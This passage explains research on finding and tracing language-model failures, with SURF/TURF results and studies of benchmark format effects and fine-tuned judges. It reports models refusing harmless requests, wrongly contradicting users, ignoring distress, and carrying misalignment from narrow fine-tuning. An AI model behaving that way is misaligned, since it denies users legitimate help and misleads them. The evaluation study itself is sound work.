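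SURF found strange failures in leading models of the time. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, and GPT-5.1 answered a few everyday "if" sentences with computer code.

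The table shows the percentage of the 75 final prompts from each search that produced a clear case of the behaviour.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
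| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

SURF looks for prompts that cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. To check that the failures weren't flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from nine searches, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording the prompts lowered them only slightly.

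The exact cue can still be hard to identify. Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts. It also answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in syntax or formatting. A tester who tried only the last wording would have missed the problem.

The tracing tool, TURF, requires the training data. It first describes every training prompt and every response with ten short attributes, and groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. Given a bad answer, it picks out the features that make it bad and finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It then checks which feature of the bad answer's prompt is most common among the prompts that go with those training responses.

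TURF traced Tülu 3's unneeded code to formal vocabulary, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses were in a single programming dataset. Rare cues can also have an effect. Only 220 of about 940,000 training prompts were about who made Tülu 3, but its responses sometimes credited its developer with other companies' models too.

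The count shows only that a feature and a behaviour occur together, and a feature that is common throughout the training data could also get a high count. Testing whether the feature causes the behaviour requires retraining. Murray and colleagues did this for another failure, in which Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". Models retrained without those examples, or with similar questions about true inventions added, denied fewer true facts and still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

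Both tools have limits. SURF searches only for behaviours that someone has described, and its attributes came from Tülu 3's prompts, so it may miss cues specific to another developer's data. It found few cases of unnecessary mathematics, but Murray and colleagues can't say whether the models are robust to this problem or the search was weak. TURF covers only supervised fine-tuning data, but later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which.

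The experiments also used single messages without the usual system prompt. With Anthropic's published system prompts, SURF found far fewer failures in the Claude models, and the remaining ones were harder to reproduce. Developers should therefore test with the system prompt and conversation history that the model will have in real use. A search without them can still find habits that might return if the system prompt changes.

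### Scores that reflect the format

A test can also mislead when the model has learned the test's format. A model that has practised many multiple-choice questions may do better on a new multiple-choice test without knowing more about the subject. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this problem from leaked test questions.

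In one study, researchers compared 56 pretrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests.

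The researchers also changed the format while keeping the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method is to take the answer text to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. Newer and older models did about equally well this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, switching to the continuation method removed most of the newer models' lead. Leaked questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice is a better explanation for the lead.

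The test format can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model typically needed 70,000 training steps before it could complete a sentence with a fact, 99,000 before it could pick the same kind of fact from a list, and 868,000 before it could answer a negated form of multiple choice. A sudden rise in a score may therefore mean that the model has learned to handle the format, not that it has learned new facts.

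A test can also miss harmful behaviour if its format differs from that of the fine-tuning data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning carried over well to new subjects when the task stayed the same, but weakened sharply when the task changed. A model that does well on general questions may still behave badly on tasks that resemble its fine-tuning data, so the test should include both kinds of task.

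### Fine-tuning as part of the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same extra training before comparing them. Otherwise a test may underestimate models that have the ability but haven't learned the format. All the models in the older Pythia family did no better than chance before this training, but afterwards they followed nearly the same trend as two newer families.

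However, the practice data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on one maths test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

One proposed test uses a short course of reinforcement learning. It starts with one labelled example, which teaches the format. The model then answers each test question several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, so no further labels are needed. Before this training, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 27 percentage points higher on average than the model they came from. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, except for a version trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, which kept its lead.

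Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. To check that their method didn't just overfit the test questions, they trained on half of them, tested on the rest, and got nearly the same results. But the method is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the original model may also have learned something from it. The result is good evidence that the original model could reach similar scores with little extra training, but weaker evidence that it already had the same ability.

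Like consistency training, this method rewards agreement without checking whether the answers are right, so it could also reward a shortcut. Any fine-tuning before a test also produces a different model from the one users will get, because the extra examples could weaken a shortcut or introduce a new one. Developers should therefore run conflict tests on the model they intend to release, and use a fine-tuned copy only to find out whether a low score comes from a missing ability or an unfamiliar format.

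### Fine-tuned judges

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers, and developers often fine-tune it for that purpose. This grader may then have shortcuts of its own, such as giving higher scores to longer answers or to whichever answer comes first.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuned judges keep working as the models they grade improve. Each judge saw a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same model, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. On difficult maths problems, the weaker models were right 17–26% of the time and the stronger ones 42–50%.

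Every judge trained on the weaker models' maths answers did worse when it graded the stronger models' answers. Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, which would lower any judge's score. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them, so at least part of the problem came from the training data. These judges also did fairly well on the weaker models' answers. All judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models.

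A model's answers change as training continues, so a judge trained on early answers may become less accurate on later ones. This complicates any comparison between checkpoints, because a falling score could reflect a change in the judge's accuracy as much as a change in the model. Having people grade a sample of answers from several checkpoints would show whether the judge's errors are growing.

Singh and colleagues did not identify which patterns their judges relied on, but conflict tests can also help with this. If the suspected shortcut is length, the tester can pair short correct answers with long incorrect ones and show each pair in both orders. If a judge does well on ordinary pairs but usually picks the long answer in these, it would give higher scores to a model that had only learned to write longer answers.
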